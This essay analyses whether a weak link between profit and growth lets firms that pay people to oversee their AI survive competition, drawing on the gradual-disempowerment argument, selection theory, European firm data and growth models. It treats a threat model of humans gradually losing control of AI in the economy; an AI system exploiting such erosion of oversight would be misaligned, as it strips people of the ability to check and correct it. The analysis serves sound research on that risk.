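# Does a weak link between profit and growth protect firms that keep costly human oversight of AI?

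## The claim that careful firms will be outcompeted, and what it assumes

Some writers on AI risk argue that firms that pay people to check their AI systems' output carefully will lose ground to competitors that do not, until people control very little of the AI used in the economy. The argument usually assumes that firms with higher profits grow faster. Economists who have tested that assumption on company records find the link weak and noisy, so a careful firm might be able to bear the extra cost for a long time, unless some other pressure prevents it.

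A firm that prepares tax returns for small businesses might use an AI system to draft each return and employ accountants to read the drafts. The accountants ask the client about anything odd, and can correct a return or refuse to file it. A rival uses the same AI system but files the drafts unread. It saves the accountants' salaries and finishes each return several days sooner, but it also pays more in penalties and refunds, and loses some clients, because of errors in the drafts.

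The first firm has human oversight, meaning people with the time, knowledge and authority to check, correct or stop what its AI system does. An accountant who gets forty seconds per return does not provide oversight, and neither does one who can flag an error but cannot hold back the filing, though the firm pays both. We call the first firm an overseen firm and its rival an unsupervised firm. Most real firms fall in between, checking some work closely and some not at all, but the pure types make the argument easier to follow.

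Competition can work against the overseen firm only if oversight has a positive net cost, meaning that it costs more than the losses it prevents. Suppose (the figures are invented) that each firm takes in $10 million a year, that the accountants and the delay they cause cost the overseen firm $500,000, and that the errors they catch would have cost it $200,000. The net cost is $300,000, or 3 percent of revenue. If tax authorities then tripled their penalties, so that the same errors would have cost $600,000, the net cost would be minus $100,000, and competition would favor the overseen firm.

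Net cost counts only the losses that fall on the firm. An AI failure that harms people who never dealt with the firm costs it nothing unless a court or regulator makes it pay, so someone can believe both that oversight is worth a great deal to society and that firms lose money on it. Timing also matters, because if checking prevents one ruinous error every twenty years, the accounts for the other nineteen show its full cost and little of its benefit, and a rival that doesn't check its AI looks better run than it is.

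### The claim in the AI literature

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through a long run of ordinary decisions, without any AI system seizing power. One of the pressures they describe is competition between firms. If AI systems make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, companies that keep strict human oversight would likely be at a significant disadvantage to companies that hand over control, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive." The paper's summary is unhedged: "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not." "Those" here means decision-makers of every kind, including people in government and cultural life as well as business. The sentence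 also appears in the lay summary of the conference version, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper mainly about national security, makes a similar argument but describes a faster process. It argues that competitors who let AI guide their decisions will outpace those who refuse. People who try to oversee the AI only find that commerce now moves faster than they can follow. Replacing human managers with AI comes to seem inevitable, because keeping them "courts immediate economic disadvantage."

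These claims differ slightly. The tax firm that keeps its accountants still relies on AI. It gets most of what AI offers and gives up some speed and money for the checking, so its handicap should be smaller than that of a firm that still prepares every return by hand. Part of what Hendrycks and colleagues write fits the firm that works by hand better than it fits the firm that checks. "Eventually" and "immediate" also describe very different timescales. Neither paper gives a rate, a size for the disadvantage, or a mechanism worked out in numbers. The wording is consistent with a handicap of 1 percent of revenue or 40 percent, and "eventually" could mean three years or eighty.

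Kulveit and colleagues also suggest that close oversight may not work, because AI labor will be too fast, too large in scale and too complex for people to follow. This worry is separate from the argument about competition, which assumes that oversight works and that somebody has to pay for it. If oversight doesn't work, a firm that keeps it is wasting its money, and it hardly matters whether the firm can afford it.

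### Where the reasoning comes from

The claim that careful firms will be outcompeted resembles an older argument in economics about profit. Textbooks assumed that firms maximize profit, and critics objected that real firms do not. Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that economists could do without the assumption. A firm facing an uncertain future cannot know which choice will earn the most, but the market selects firms by their results, whatever their reasons: "those who realize positive profits are the survivors; those who suffer losses disappear."

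One of Alchian's illustrations closely resembles the case of the two tax firms. Suppose wages rise, and every employer tells a researcher that the size of the workforce will stay the same. Firms that happen to use less labor per unit of capital now have lower costs than the rest, so they are more likely to survive. After a while, the average surviving firm uses less labor than the average firm did before, even though no employer has changed anything. The claim about oversight is roughly the same argument, with accountants as the labor and cheaper AI in place of higher wages.

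Alchian's test is mild, though. A firm has to make a profit, but not the largest profit possible. Its survival depends on how it compares with its actual competitors, so if every tax preparer in town pays accountants to check the drafts, none of them is at a disadvantage. If a firm with human oversight earns a profit of 10 percent of revenue and a rival without it earns 13 percent, the first firm still passes the test every year, unless the rival cuts its prices or grows so much that the first firm's profit turns into a loss.

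Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion in a 1953 essay on economic method. He wrote that a business that acts in a way consistent with maximizing returns "will prosper and acquire resources with which to expand" (quoted at the start of Blume and Easley's 2002 paper, *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*). Other businesses tend to lose resources and survive only while outsiders supply more. Economists may therefore treat firms as if they maximized profit, whatever goes on inside them. By that standard, a firm whose oversight has any net cost, however small, will be driven out of the market. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, a 2017 survey of such arguments, calls Alchian's version much milder, since Alchian expected survivors to be better than their rivals and Friedman expected them to be optimal. The sweeping form of the AI claim needs something like Friedman's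 version, because it predicts that firms with oversight will disappear even if they are profitable.

Sidney Winter examined Friedman's argument in a Yale dissertation, which appeared as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (1964) and is much less well known than Friedman's essay (Hodgson, 1994, *Optimisation and Evolution*). Winter built simple models of an evolving industry to find the conditions under which maximizers would take over. The conclusion was sensitive to several assumptions that Friedman had not mentioned, as Winter (2016) recalled in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*.

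Two of the conditions matter for oversight. Firms that earn more must spend the extra profit on growth, and firms must keep operating the same way. If a firm that doesn't have people check its AI hires checkers next year, this year's extra profit will have enlarged a firm that now has oversight, and the industry as a whole may end up no more careless than it was.

Blume and Easley later modeled an industry in which both conditions hold exactly. No firm can borrow or sell shares. Each firm has one owner, who divides the year's revenue between personal consumption and inputs for next year, and each firm follows a fixed rule for choosing what to produce. They proved that survival depends on the return on reinvested money multiplied by the owner's discount factor, a number below 1 that measures how much weight the owner gives to next year relative to this one. If this figure stays below a rival's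 by a steady margin, the firm's share of the industry's capital falls toward zero.

So if the two owners are equally patient and the handicap is permanent, the overseen firm loses, however small the handicap is. But it may win if its owner is more patient. Suppose a dollar invested in the overseen firm returns $1.10, a dollar invested in the unsupervised firm returns $1.13, and the owners' discount factors are 0.95 and 0.92, respectively. Multiplying each return by the owner's discount factor gives 1.045 for the overseen firm and about 1.040 for the unsupervised one. The overseen firm wins because its owner's patience more than makes up for the lower return.

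This theorem is about as good a proof as the claim could have, but it describes only where capital ends up after unlimited time, not how long that takes. It also requires the handicap to last, and prices in the model change as firms grow, which can change which firms are more profitable. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, note that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones for this reason. In the tax business, the handicap depends on how many errors the current AI system makes and how much courts and tax authorities penalize them. Both could change within a few years, and oversight could then turn from a net cost into a net saving.

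### From lower cost to larger share

The argument is that the unsupervised firm has lower costs and so makes a higher profit, that the higher profit makes it grow faster, and that faster growth gives it a larger share of the market. Market selection is change in the mix of firms caused by some growing, shrinking, entering or exiting. It can change an industry's average even when no firm changes its behavior, as in Alchian's wage example. The argument describes one form of market selection, differential growth, in which all the firms survive but grow at different rates.

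If the two firms charge about the same price, the one with lower costs earns more profit. Some clients may pay extra for a return that an accountant has read, which would reduce the difference. The profit gap, Δ, is the remaining difference in profit margin (profit as a share of revenue) between unsupervised and overseen firms. With margins of 13 and 10 percent, Δ is 3 percentage points. The unsupervised firm could also use its saving to cut prices, which would win clients directly without first raising its profit. Whatever it spends on price cuts would not add to its margin.

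The AI papers give no number for the next step, from profit to growth. The profit–growth slope, b, is how much faster a firm grows, on average, for each extra point of profit margin. If b were 1, the unsupervised tax firm would on average grow 3 percentage points a year faster than the overseen firm. If b were 0.05, the difference would be 0.15 points, too small for anyone running either firm to notice. The slope need not be large. After a good year, a firm can pay its owners, reduce its debts, raise salaries or keep the cash. It may have run out of clients within reach, or its founder may prefer its present size. And a firm with thin margins can grow quickly on borrowed money, or because a competitor closed.

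The last step is arithmetic. A firm that grows faster than the rest of its market gains share, and a small difference in growth becomes a large difference in size only if the growth difference persists for enough years.

Even if b is low, careful firms could be outcompeted in ways that don't depend on more profitable firms growing faster. A firm that loses money for long enough closes, and its clients go to the remaining firms, whether or not those firms had been investing their profits in expansion. Investors can also fund firms they expect to be profitable, which lets those firms expand before they have earned anything. Kulveit and colleagues think investors will prefer AI-driven companies because these can scale up more efficiently than companies that depend on people. But backers who value oversight could also keep a firm with human oversight in business through years of poor returns,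 as Friedman's remark about outside resources implies.

Firms may also drop oversight by imitating their rivals. Alchian expected firms to copy whatever successful firms seemed to have in common, often as a rough rule and without knowing whether it had caused the success. The owner of the overseen tax firm may see the rival's higher margins and let the accountants go, even if the rival hasn't grown. AI might also raise b, if it makes expansion easier for any firm with money to spend.

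### Three meanings of "outcompeted"

The claim that a firm that keeps human oversight of its AI will be outcompeted can mean that it will shrink, that it will go out of business, or that it will give up oversight to avoid either. Shrinking here means losing market share. In a growing industry, such a firm could lose share for decades while hiring more accountants every year.

Lower profit is also an imperfect guide to whether a firm will fail. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 result by Dutta and Radner, whose firms face random profits and pay dividends to their owners. The policy that maximizes expected profit limits how much a firm keeps in reserve, so a long enough string of losses will bankrupt it, and other policies give it a better chance of surviving. Dutta and Radner were not writing about oversight, but their distinction between maximizing profit and surviving applies to it. A firm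 without human oversight of its AI could have a higher average profit and still be more likely to fail, if a single bad error can exhaust its reserves.

A firm that gives up oversight does not shrink or close. Economists would call this within-firm change, meaning that an industry's average changes because firms alter their own practices, without market share moving between them.

Suppose overseen firms prepare half of a town's tax returns, and ten years later they prepare a quarter. Every overseen firm could have lost half its share, half of them could have closed and lost their clients to unsupervised firms, or half could have dismissed their accountants and kept their clients. The number of returns checked by a person is the same in each case, but the chances of recovery differ. If the overseen firms only lost share, they still employ people who know how to check a return, and they could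 win the share back if penalties rose. If firms dismissed their accountants, a researcher who looked only at growth rates and closures would miss the decline in oversight.

The AI papers use more than one of these meanings. Kulveit and colleagues use the word "displaced," which suggests a firm that shrinks or dies. Hendrycks and colleagues write that those who fall behind will have little choice but to go along with market pressures, which sounds more like a firm that gives in. A low b bears most directly on shrinking, because it is the only one of the three outcomes that must come about through differences in growth.

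## How well profit predicts growth

Economists estimate the profit–growth slope, b, by comparing profit margins with sales growth in the accounts of thousands of firms. They can then report the slope and the share of variation explained, which is the fraction of the differences in growth, between firms and between years, that could be predicted from profit alone. The rest is noise, such as contracts won or lost, a new product, a founder's illness, or accounting errors.

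A steep slope can go with a tiny explained share. When profit is the only predictor,

explained share = (b × spread of margins ÷ spread of growth rates)²

where each spread is a standard deviation. Suppose (the figures are invented) that b is 0.7, that margins have a spread of 8 points and that growth rates have a spread of 25 points. The explained share is then only 5 percent, so a person who knew every firm's margin would still guess badly about which firms will grow. Yet a firm with a margin 10 points above another's would, on average, grow 7 points a year faster, which is a lot. If growth rates varied half as much, the same slope would explain 20 percent.

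The slope b matters more than the explained share for the claim about oversight. It determines how fast overseen firms as a group lose ground to unsupervised ones, while the explained share determines how well anyone could predict what happens to a single firm. Economists who call the link between profit and growth weak often mean that the explained share is low, which doesn't imply that b is close to zero.

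### Italian and French manufacturers

*Corporate performances and market selection* (Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues, 2010) provides the most detailed evidence. It uses records of manufacturing firms with 20 or more employees, covering 1991 to 2004 in Italy and 1989 to 2004 in France. It measures growth as the yearly change in a firm's sales after inflation, and profit as the gross operating margin (value added minus labor costs) divided by sales. The wages of people who check an AI system's work would count as labor costs, so dismissing them would immediately raise this profit measure if nothing else changed. The study analyzes each narrow industry separately, such as footwear or machine tools, so it mostly compares firms with their own competitors.

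Bottazzi and colleagues first plotted growth against margin for the firms in an industry in a single year, and drew a curve through the average growth of firms at each level of margin. The curve was roughly flat, so firms with higher margins didn't grow visibly faster. They print the charts for textile weaving and machine tools in 2004 and report the same pattern for other industries and years. More productive firms did earn clearly higher margins, so lower costs do seem to lead to higher profit.

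A curve that looks flat on these charts could still have a slope that would matter over twenty years, because the vertical axis has to fit both firms that lost more than half their sales and firms that more than doubled them. If b were 0.3, a firm with a 20 percent margin would grow 6 percentage points faster than a firm with no margin, but the difference would take up about 3 percent of the chart's height.

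Bottazzi and colleagues next ran a regression that gives each firm its own constant, to absorb any permanent differences between firms. It tests whether a firm grows faster in years when its margin is unusually high for that firm. They ran the regression on yearly figures and then on averages over four or five years. They report a separate estimate for each industry, and the table gives the median across industries.

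| | Italy (42 industries) | France (32 industries) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, yearly figures | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Slope, multi-year averages | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Explained share, yearly figures | 7.2% | 8.5% |
| Explained share, multi-year averages | 3.2% | 4.4% |

The yearly slopes are fairly large. With a profit gap, Δ, of 3 percentage points, as between the two tax firms, a slope of 0.72 would mean the unsupervised firm grows about 2 points a year faster. But this regression uses margin and growth from the same year, and a good year for sales can itself raise the margin, since revenue goes up while rent and most salaries stay the same. This may partly explain why the slopes fall by roughly half when the figures are averaged over several years. Bottazzi and colleagues also tried earlier years' values as predictors and report that the pattern did not change. The multi-year slopes also vary a lot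 between industries. Twelve of the 74 are negative, including those for Italian dairies and drinks makers, and a few exceed 1.

The explained shares should be read with care because the paper's text is inconsistent with its tables. Bottazzi and colleagues calculate the share with the formula above, which gives a fraction of all the variation in growth. But in the text they describe it as a fraction of the variation explained by the whole regression, including the firm constants. For Italian meat producers, in a similar regression on productivity, the formula gives 4.8 percent. Bottazzi and colleagues then take 4.8 percent of the 22 percent explained by the full regression and arrive at "a mere 1%."

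They write that profit accounts for about 5 percent of the variance in growth in most cases. By their formula, 55 of the 74 yearly estimates are above 5 percent, and the figure is about a third for Italian dairies, drinks makers and basic chemicals. The other reading would put the typical figure nearer 2 percent. The formula is the better guide because it is the standard way to calculate a share of total variance. By that measure, something other than profit still accounts for more than 90 percent of the variance in growth in most industries.

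### Steady profits, unsteady growth

Bottazzi and colleagues also measured how much of a firm's profitability and growth carries over from one year to the next. The average coefficient for profitability was 0.94 in Italy and 0.97 in France, compared with 0.19 and 0.17 for growth. So a firm whose margin is 10 points above average this year can expect to be more than 9 points above average next year, whereas a firm that grows 10 points faster than average can expect a lead of about 2 points next year and almost none the year after.

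Even that may overstate how steady growth is. *A Closer Look at Serial Growth Rate Correlation* (Coad, 2006) followed 10,000 French manufacturers for seven years and found that small firms tended to have a poor year of growth after a good one, while larger firms tended to repeat the previous year's growth. Small firms with an extreme year in either direction rarely had another like it.

This contrast is part of the reason profit explains so little of the variation in growth. A margin that barely changes cannot explain large year-to-year swings in growth, though it could still affect a firm's average growth over a decade. If savings from dropping oversight behave like other differences in margin, the unsupervised tax firm will still have most of its advantage several years later. But the overseen firm's lower margin should also stay positive. Low-margin firms stayed in the Italian and French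 markets year after year, which fits Alchian's mild test of survival better than Friedman's strict one.

### Whether profit comes first

The argument depends on profit causing growth, and several studies have tried to establish which comes first. Coad (2007) tracked 9,721 French manufacturers from 1996 to 2002 in *Testing the Principle of "Growth of the Fitter"*. The method was meant to remove both permanent differences between firms and feedback from growth to profit. Past profits raised later growth in sales and employment but lowered growth in value added. Growth also had a strong effect on profits.

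In Italy, profit growth barely predicts a firm's later growth. Coad, Rao and Tamagni, in *Growth processes of Italian manufacturing firms*, used census data for 1989 to 1997 to predict each year's growth in sales, employment, profits and productivity from the previous years' growth in all four. They preferred a regression that fits the median firm, because a few firms with extreme growth rates can distort an ordinary one. In the version that looks back one year, a firm whose profits had grown 10 points faster than other firms' could expect its sales to grow 0.06 points slower the next year, a negligible difference. A firm whose sales had grown 10 points faster could expect its profits to grow 3 points faster. Hiring tended to come first, then sales, then profit. Coad (2010), in *Exploring the processes of firm growth*, had found the same order in French manufacturing, again with little growth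 in sales or employment after a rise in profits.

But b concerns high profits, not rising ones. Coad and colleagues also ran a version with the level of the profit margin in place of profit growth, partly because firms with losses had dropped out of the main analysis. In that version, an extra point of margin predicted only 0.0001 points of extra sales growth the following year. Taken at face value, that would make b practically zero.

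One reason to distrust this figure is that, in the same set of results, a firm's margin last year has a coefficient of only 0.0001 in predicting its margin this year. Bottazzi and colleagues put that coefficient at 0.94 for Italian manufacturers over an overlapping period, and it is hard to believe that both describe ordinary firms. A few firms with hardly any sales, and therefore enormous positive or negative margins, could produce the near-zero coefficient, because median regression protects against extreme growth rates but not against extreme values of the predictor. The finding about profit growth doesn't have this problem.

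The estimates therefore support a b between zero and about 0.45 for a lasting difference in margin. With a Δ of 3 points, the unsupervised firm would grow between zero and about 1.4 points a year faster than the overseen firm.

### A better year or a better firm

The Italian and French regressions include a constant for each firm, which removes permanent differences between firms. This is a problem for studying oversight, because a firm that always has oversight differs permanently from one that never does. *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) objected to the removal of permanent differences in the earlier study, with which it shares two authors, and used a method that keeps each firm's average in the comparison. It examined productivity, measured as value added per employee, in about 36,000 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, the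 United Kingdom and the United States between 2000 and 2007.

Productivity explained more of the variation in growth than the earlier study had found: 19 percent in the median French industry, 18 percent in Germany, 15 percent in the United States and 14 percent in Britain. Nearly all of this came from changes in productivity rather than its level.

In the median industry, being 10 percent more productive this year was associated with sales growth about 2 percentage points faster, and having been 10 percent more productive last year with growth about 2 points slower. A firm that becomes 10 percent more productive and stays that way therefore grows faster for one year. After that, the two effects cancel and it grows at the same rate as other firms.

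If lower costs from dropping oversight work the same way, the unsupervised tax firm would gain some clients in the first year and then keep a slightly larger share, without pulling further ahead. The claim that careful firms will be outcompeted is true only if the advantage keeps producing extra growth every year. Even the first-year gain may be overstated, because value added per employee rises automatically when sales jump and the workforce stays the same, so some of the link could run from sales to productivity. Dosi and colleagues found no sign that past growth affected later productivity in a way that would make them underestimate the link, and thought the remaining errors would more likely exaggerate it.

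Most of this evidence is about established manufacturers, but much of the work that AI might do is in services. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'*, studied American businesses founded in 2004, including service firms, over their first eight years. Profitability had a negligible effect on which of them grew. Productivity mattered more, again mainly through improvements. Productivity's effect was stronger in services, low-technology industries and markets less dominated by a few large firms, a description that fits tax preparation quite well.

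Other studies of young firms have conflicting results. According to the same paper, profitable young firms grew faster in knowledge-intensive Swedish industries, profit made no significant difference to the growth of new Spanish manufacturers, and more profitable young listed companies in South Korea grew more slowly. The value of b is probably not the same for all firms.

Newer work suggests that the relationship may also not be a straight line. Yang, Cozzarin and Heinrich (2025), in *Productivity dispersion and firm growth in Canada*, used corporate tax records and found that growth in fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, first rises with labor productivity and then falls (an inverted U). A straight line fitted to such a curve averages the rising and falling parts, so it can come out flat even though neither part is flat. Whether a cost advantage helps a rival grow would then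 depend on where the firm that keeps human oversight sits on the curve.

Among very large firms, productivity seems to matter less than the ability to expand. According to *Scalable versus Productive Technologies*, productivity rises with revenue up to about the 90th percentile of firms and then declines sharply among the largest. The largest firms instead have higher returns to scale, meaning that their output rises by more when they increase all their inputs together. A firm could therefore have low costs and a good margin at its present size but operate in a way that wouldn't work at ten times that size.

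There is also evidence that lasting advantages make firms larger, given enough time. Kondziella (2026), in *Recent Changes in Firm Dynamics and the Nature of Rising Firm-Size Dispersion*, found that the sizes of Swedish firms spread further apart between 1997 and 2017. Most of the increase was among firms of the same age, and it was concentrated in older firms and absent in young ones. In Kondziella's model, a wider permanent gap in productivity reproduces this pattern, while cheaper expansion or higher barriers to entry do not. This inference rests on a model and gives no estimate of b. But Bottazzi and colleagues had warned that their records were too short to show what happens over decades, and the effect of a slope too small to detect in eight years of noisy data could still build up over thirty.

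### Why the measured slope may be too low

The relevant measure for oversight is how much faster a firm grows when only its costs are lower. Accounting margins are a poor proxy for that cost advantage, and most of their flaws make the measured effect on growth too small.

Random error in recorded margins flattens the measured slope. If a fifth of the recorded variation in margins is random error unrelated to growth, the measured slope will be four-fifths of the true one. Gross operating margin adds another error because it subtracts wages but not the cost of equipment, so a factory with expensive machines can look more profitable than it is. Giving each firm its own constant makes the problem worse, because true margins change so little from year to year that much of the remaining variation may be error. Averaging over several years should reduce this error and steepen the slope. The Italian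 and French slopes flattened instead, which suggests that feedback from sales to margins distorted the yearly figures more than this error did.

Price cuts also lower the slope. If the unsupervised tax firm passes its entire saving on to clients, Δ is zero in the accounts even though the firm grows. A researcher would conclude that profit has little to do with growth, although a cost advantage caused all of the growth. Productivity figures don't fully avoid the problem, because value added also falls when a firm lowers its prices. Bottazzi and colleagues cite work by Foster and others, who separated physical efficiency from the margins firms charge and found that they seemed to move in opposite directions.

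Some firms have high margins because they have little competition. The only tax preparer in a remote town can charge high prices but has no room to grow. Such firms combine high profit with slow growth, which lowers the slope for the whole sample. But they aren't evidence of how much a cost advantage helps a firm that has competitors.

Even a narrow industry can contain firms that don't compete with each other. Dosi and colleagues point out that Fiat and Ferrari both make cars, but a difference in productivity between them does little to predict which will gain customers. They suggest that efficiency may matter a good deal within each part of a market, and that researchers can miss this when they pool the parts. The two tax firms serve the same small businesses in the same place, so the slope between them could be steeper than the slope for their industry.

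Demand has the opposite effect. A firm whose service becomes popular can raise its prices and grow at the same time, which makes the slope look steeper than lower costs alone would. To separate the effects of demand and costs, a researcher would need firms whose costs changed for reasons unrelated to their customers, such as a new rule requiring only some tax preparers to have a person read every return.

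## How a weak link slows selection, and what noise adds

A small difference in growth can decide which type of firm dominates a market if the difference lasts long enough. Evolutionary economists calculate how long this takes using the replicator equation from biology, in which a type's market share rises in proportion to how far its growth exceeds the market average.

Suppose unsupervised firms prepare 10 percent of a town's tax returns and grow 5 percent a year, while overseen firms grow 4 percent. Average growth, weighted by share, is 4.1 percent. The unsupervised firms beat the average by 0.9 points, so their share rises by about 0.9 percent of itself, from 10 percent to 10.09 percent. Once they hold half the market, the average is 4.5 percent and they gain about 0.25 points of share a year. At 90 percent, most of their competitors are other unsupervised firms, so they beat the average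 by only 0.1 points and gain about 0.09 points of share a year. Their share therefore follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at both ends and fastest in the middle.

### How long the change takes

The share rises unevenly, but the ratio of the two types' shares grows at a steady rate. If unsupervised firms grow faster by bΔ a year, the natural logarithm of the ratio rises by bΔ every year, whatever happens to the size of the whole market. As unsupervised firms go from 10 to 90 percent of the market, the ratio goes from 1/9 to 9, which is an 81-fold increase. So

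years from 10% to 90% = ln(81) ÷ (b × Δ) ≈ 4.4 ÷ (b × Δ)

with Δ written as a fraction, so that 5 points is 0.05. Half of that time goes on the climb from 10 to 50 percent. A practice that starts at 1 percent needs slightly longer than that just to reach 10 percent.

The table gives four cases. The last column shows what ten years would do to overseen firms that start with half the market.

| Slope b | Profit gap Δ | Growth gap per year | Years from 10% to 90% | Overseen share after 10 years |
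|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 points | 0.5 points | about 880 | 48.8% |
| 0.1 | 40 points | 4 points | about 110 | 40.1% |
| 1 | 5 points | 5 points | about 88 | 37.8% |
| 1 | 40 points | 40 points | about 11 | 1.8% |

These illustrations deliberately use widely spaced values of b and Δ. In the slowest case, hardly anyone would notice the change. If the town files 10,000 returns a year and the two types of firm start with equal shares, about a dozen returns a year move from overseen firms to unsupervised ones.

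Most of the slopes that Bottazzi and colleagues estimated over several years fall between the table's two values of b. They measured growth as the change in the logarithm of sales, so their slopes fit the formula without adjustment. With the Italian median of 0.31 and a 5-point gap, unsupervised firms would take about 280 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. With the French median of 0.45, they would take about 195 years. With a 40-point gap, the times are 35 and 24 years.

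A slope of 1 is high by this evidence, since only five of the 74 industry estimates exceed it. Industries differ so much that a single figure can mislead. With a 5-point gap, the slope for French footwear (1.13) gives 78 years, and the slope for French publishing (0.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero) gives about 8,000 years.

Because b and Δ enter the formula only as a product, a large gap can make up for a weak link. The second and third rows of the table have nearly the same growth gap, although one slope is a tenth of the other. A slope of 0.1 protects overseen firms for centuries if oversight costs a net few percent of revenue, but for much less time if it costs several times more.

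The formula also assumes that a lasting advantage adds to growth every year. If it instead adds to growth for only one year, as Dosi and colleagues found for productivity, market shares soon stop changing. With 2 points of extra growth in that year, unsupervised firms that start with half the market would rise to 50.5 percent and stay there, so this advantage alone would never take them to 90 percent.

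### Luck between firms

None of these times depends on how noisy growth is. Noise makes some firms grow and others shrink, but if it affects both types of firm alike, it cancels out of the averages. Those averages determine how fast a practice spreads through a large market. Noise has much more influence on which firms end up large.

To compare the two effects, suppose a market has N overseen and N unsupervised firms, all the same size. Each firm's growth in a given year is the average for its type plus a random shock with standard deviation σ, independent of all the other shocks. After T years, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' average growth rates is √(2σ²/(NT)). The true difference, bΔ, exceeds two standard errors once

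T > 8σ² ÷ (N × (bΔ)²)

By then there is about a 98 percent chance that the unsupervised group has grown faster. The next table uses the slowest case above, where the growth gap is 0.5 points a year. Its σ of 25 points is invented but plausible.

| Firms of each type | Years until the gap exceeds two standard errors | Chance that the overseen group has grown faster after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 47% |
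| 10 | 2,000 | 42% |
| 100 | 200 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2% |

With only the two tax firms, selection hardly matters over an owner's career. If they start at the same size, there is about an even chance that after twenty years one will be nearly three times the size of the other, or more. The unsupervised firm's advantage would by itself make it about 10 percent larger. Even after 880 years, the overseen firm would have a one in three chance of being larger.

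If σ doubled to 50 points, every waiting time in this table would be four times as long, but the 880 years from the first table would stay the same. So a low explained share is little help in predicting whether a practice will spread.

In a small market, luck can take longer to average out than selection takes to work. With a growth gap of 0.5 points, luck takes more than 880 years to average out if there are fewer than about 23 firms of each type. So in a town with a dozen tax preparers, the more expensive practice could end up dominant. With a growth gap of 4 points, the same is true only if there are fewer than three firms of each type.

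The formula probably understates luck's effect on market share because it weights every firm equally. Random growth makes firms unequal in size, and shocks to the largest firms then have more effect. After twenty years of these shocks, a market of a thousand firms that started at equal size would be about as concentrated as a market of 290 equal firms.

The shocks may not be independent either. Unsupervised firms that use the same AI system could all make the same mistake in the same year, and adding more firms would not average that out. If shared shocks shift the growth gap randomly each year, with a standard deviation of 5 points, the wait is at least 400 years however many firms there are.

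An owner in a town with ten firms of each type therefore cannot tell from competitors' growth whether oversight loses a firm clients, but can see the accountants' salaries. If the growth gap is this small, any pressure to drop oversight will come from the firm's own accounts long before it comes from lost business.

### When luck lasts

So far this section has assumed that each year's luck is independent of the last, but some luck persists. A tax firm that happens to sign an exclusive deal with a popular bookkeeping program may benefit for decades. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) showed in *When More Selection Is Worse* that continued selection can reverse its earlier gains when luck lasts and is sometimes extreme.

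Their simplest simulation has 50 firms. Each is equally likely to have high skill, which adds 1 unit to its performance, or low skill, which adds nothing. Performance is skill plus luck, and both stay fixed for the life of the firm. Every period, the worst-performing tenth of firms leave, and new firms drawn the same way replace them. When luck follows a normal distribution, the proportion of skilled firms keeps rising. When luck follows a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are far more common, the proportion rises for a while and then falls back toward half. In that case, a firm that has survived 100 periods is less likely to be skilled than one that has survived 20.

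The reversal happens because the standard for survival rises as weak firms leave. At first, unskilled firms fail more often. The unskilled firms that remain have had exceptional luck and are well above the standard, while many skilled firms survived with moderate luck and are only just above it. As the standard keeps rising, those skilled firms fall below it. Eventually only firms with extreme luck survive, and skill makes almost no difference.

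In the tax market, doing without oversight would count as the skill, but only in the sense that it lowers costs. A saving of 3 points matters when firms are otherwise similar, but very little when some have exclusive deals worth 40 points. After enough rounds, overseen firms would be about as common among the survivors as among new entrants. This kind of luck wouldn't give oversight an advantage, but it would stop the cheaper practice from taking over.

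Denrell and colleagues got a similar result from differential growth alone, with no firms exiting. A firm grows by 10 percent if it performs above the market average and shrinks by 10 percent if it performs below. With long-tailed luck, the share held by skilled firms rises and then falls, until one firm has nearly the whole market. That firm got there by luck and is hardly more likely than an average firm to be skilled.

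How far this applies to real firms depends mainly on whether luck lasts. Denrell and colleagues proved that if firms draw new luck every period, the proportion of skilled firms always rises, even with a long tail. It also applies only if survival depends on beating other firms. If every firm above a fixed standard survives, as in Alchian's test of positive profit, the proportion of skilled firms never falls.

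Profit looks more suitable than growth. Italian and French profit margins carried over from year to year with coefficients above 0.9, though some of that persistence must reflect skill. In simulations where past performance fades gradually, a coefficient of 0.9 was enough to produce the reversal, while 0.8 only stopped the rise. But 35 percent of firms exited in every period of those simulations, which is a very high rate if a period is a year. Bottazzi and colleagues cite evidence that about half of new firms close within five years, or roughly 13 percent a year, even though new firms are the most likely to close.

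Denrell and colleagues also suggest that their model could help explain the weak link between productivity and growth. Firms' growth rates tend to follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and fairly heavy tails, and in the model this makes the proportion of skilled firms level off. But this result assumes that a firm's luck is fixed for life, whereas very little of a firm's growth carries over to the next year. Their proof for luck that is drawn anew fits growth better, and it implies that skilled firms would keep gaining.

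The argument is stronger for firm size, because size accumulates all the past shocks. If size itself gives a firm an advantage, an early run of luck can keep it ahead for a long time. Denrell and colleagues give the example of products that become more useful as more people use them. Whether a firm selling such a product kept its human oversight or never had any might make little difference to its position.

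### Whether firms can evolve

The calculations so far treat firms a little like organisms, and some writers think the comparison fails. Their argument uses Price's equation, a general formula for selection. In its simplest form it is

change in average characteristic = covariance(relative fitness, characteristic)

where covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. For firms, relative fitness can be growth compared with the market average. If each unsupervised firm scores 1 and each overseen firm scores 0, the average score, weighted by sales, is the unsupervised firms' market share. The covariance is then that share, times the overseen firms' share, times the growth gap. With the market evenly split and a gap of 1 point, it is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.01, or a quarter of a point a year, as in the example at the start. The replicator equation is a special case of Price's.

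The simplest form of the equation applies when characteristics pass on unchanged. Otherwise, it needs a correction term. For an industry, that term covers changes within firms, such as when a tax firm dismisses the accountants who oversee its AI.

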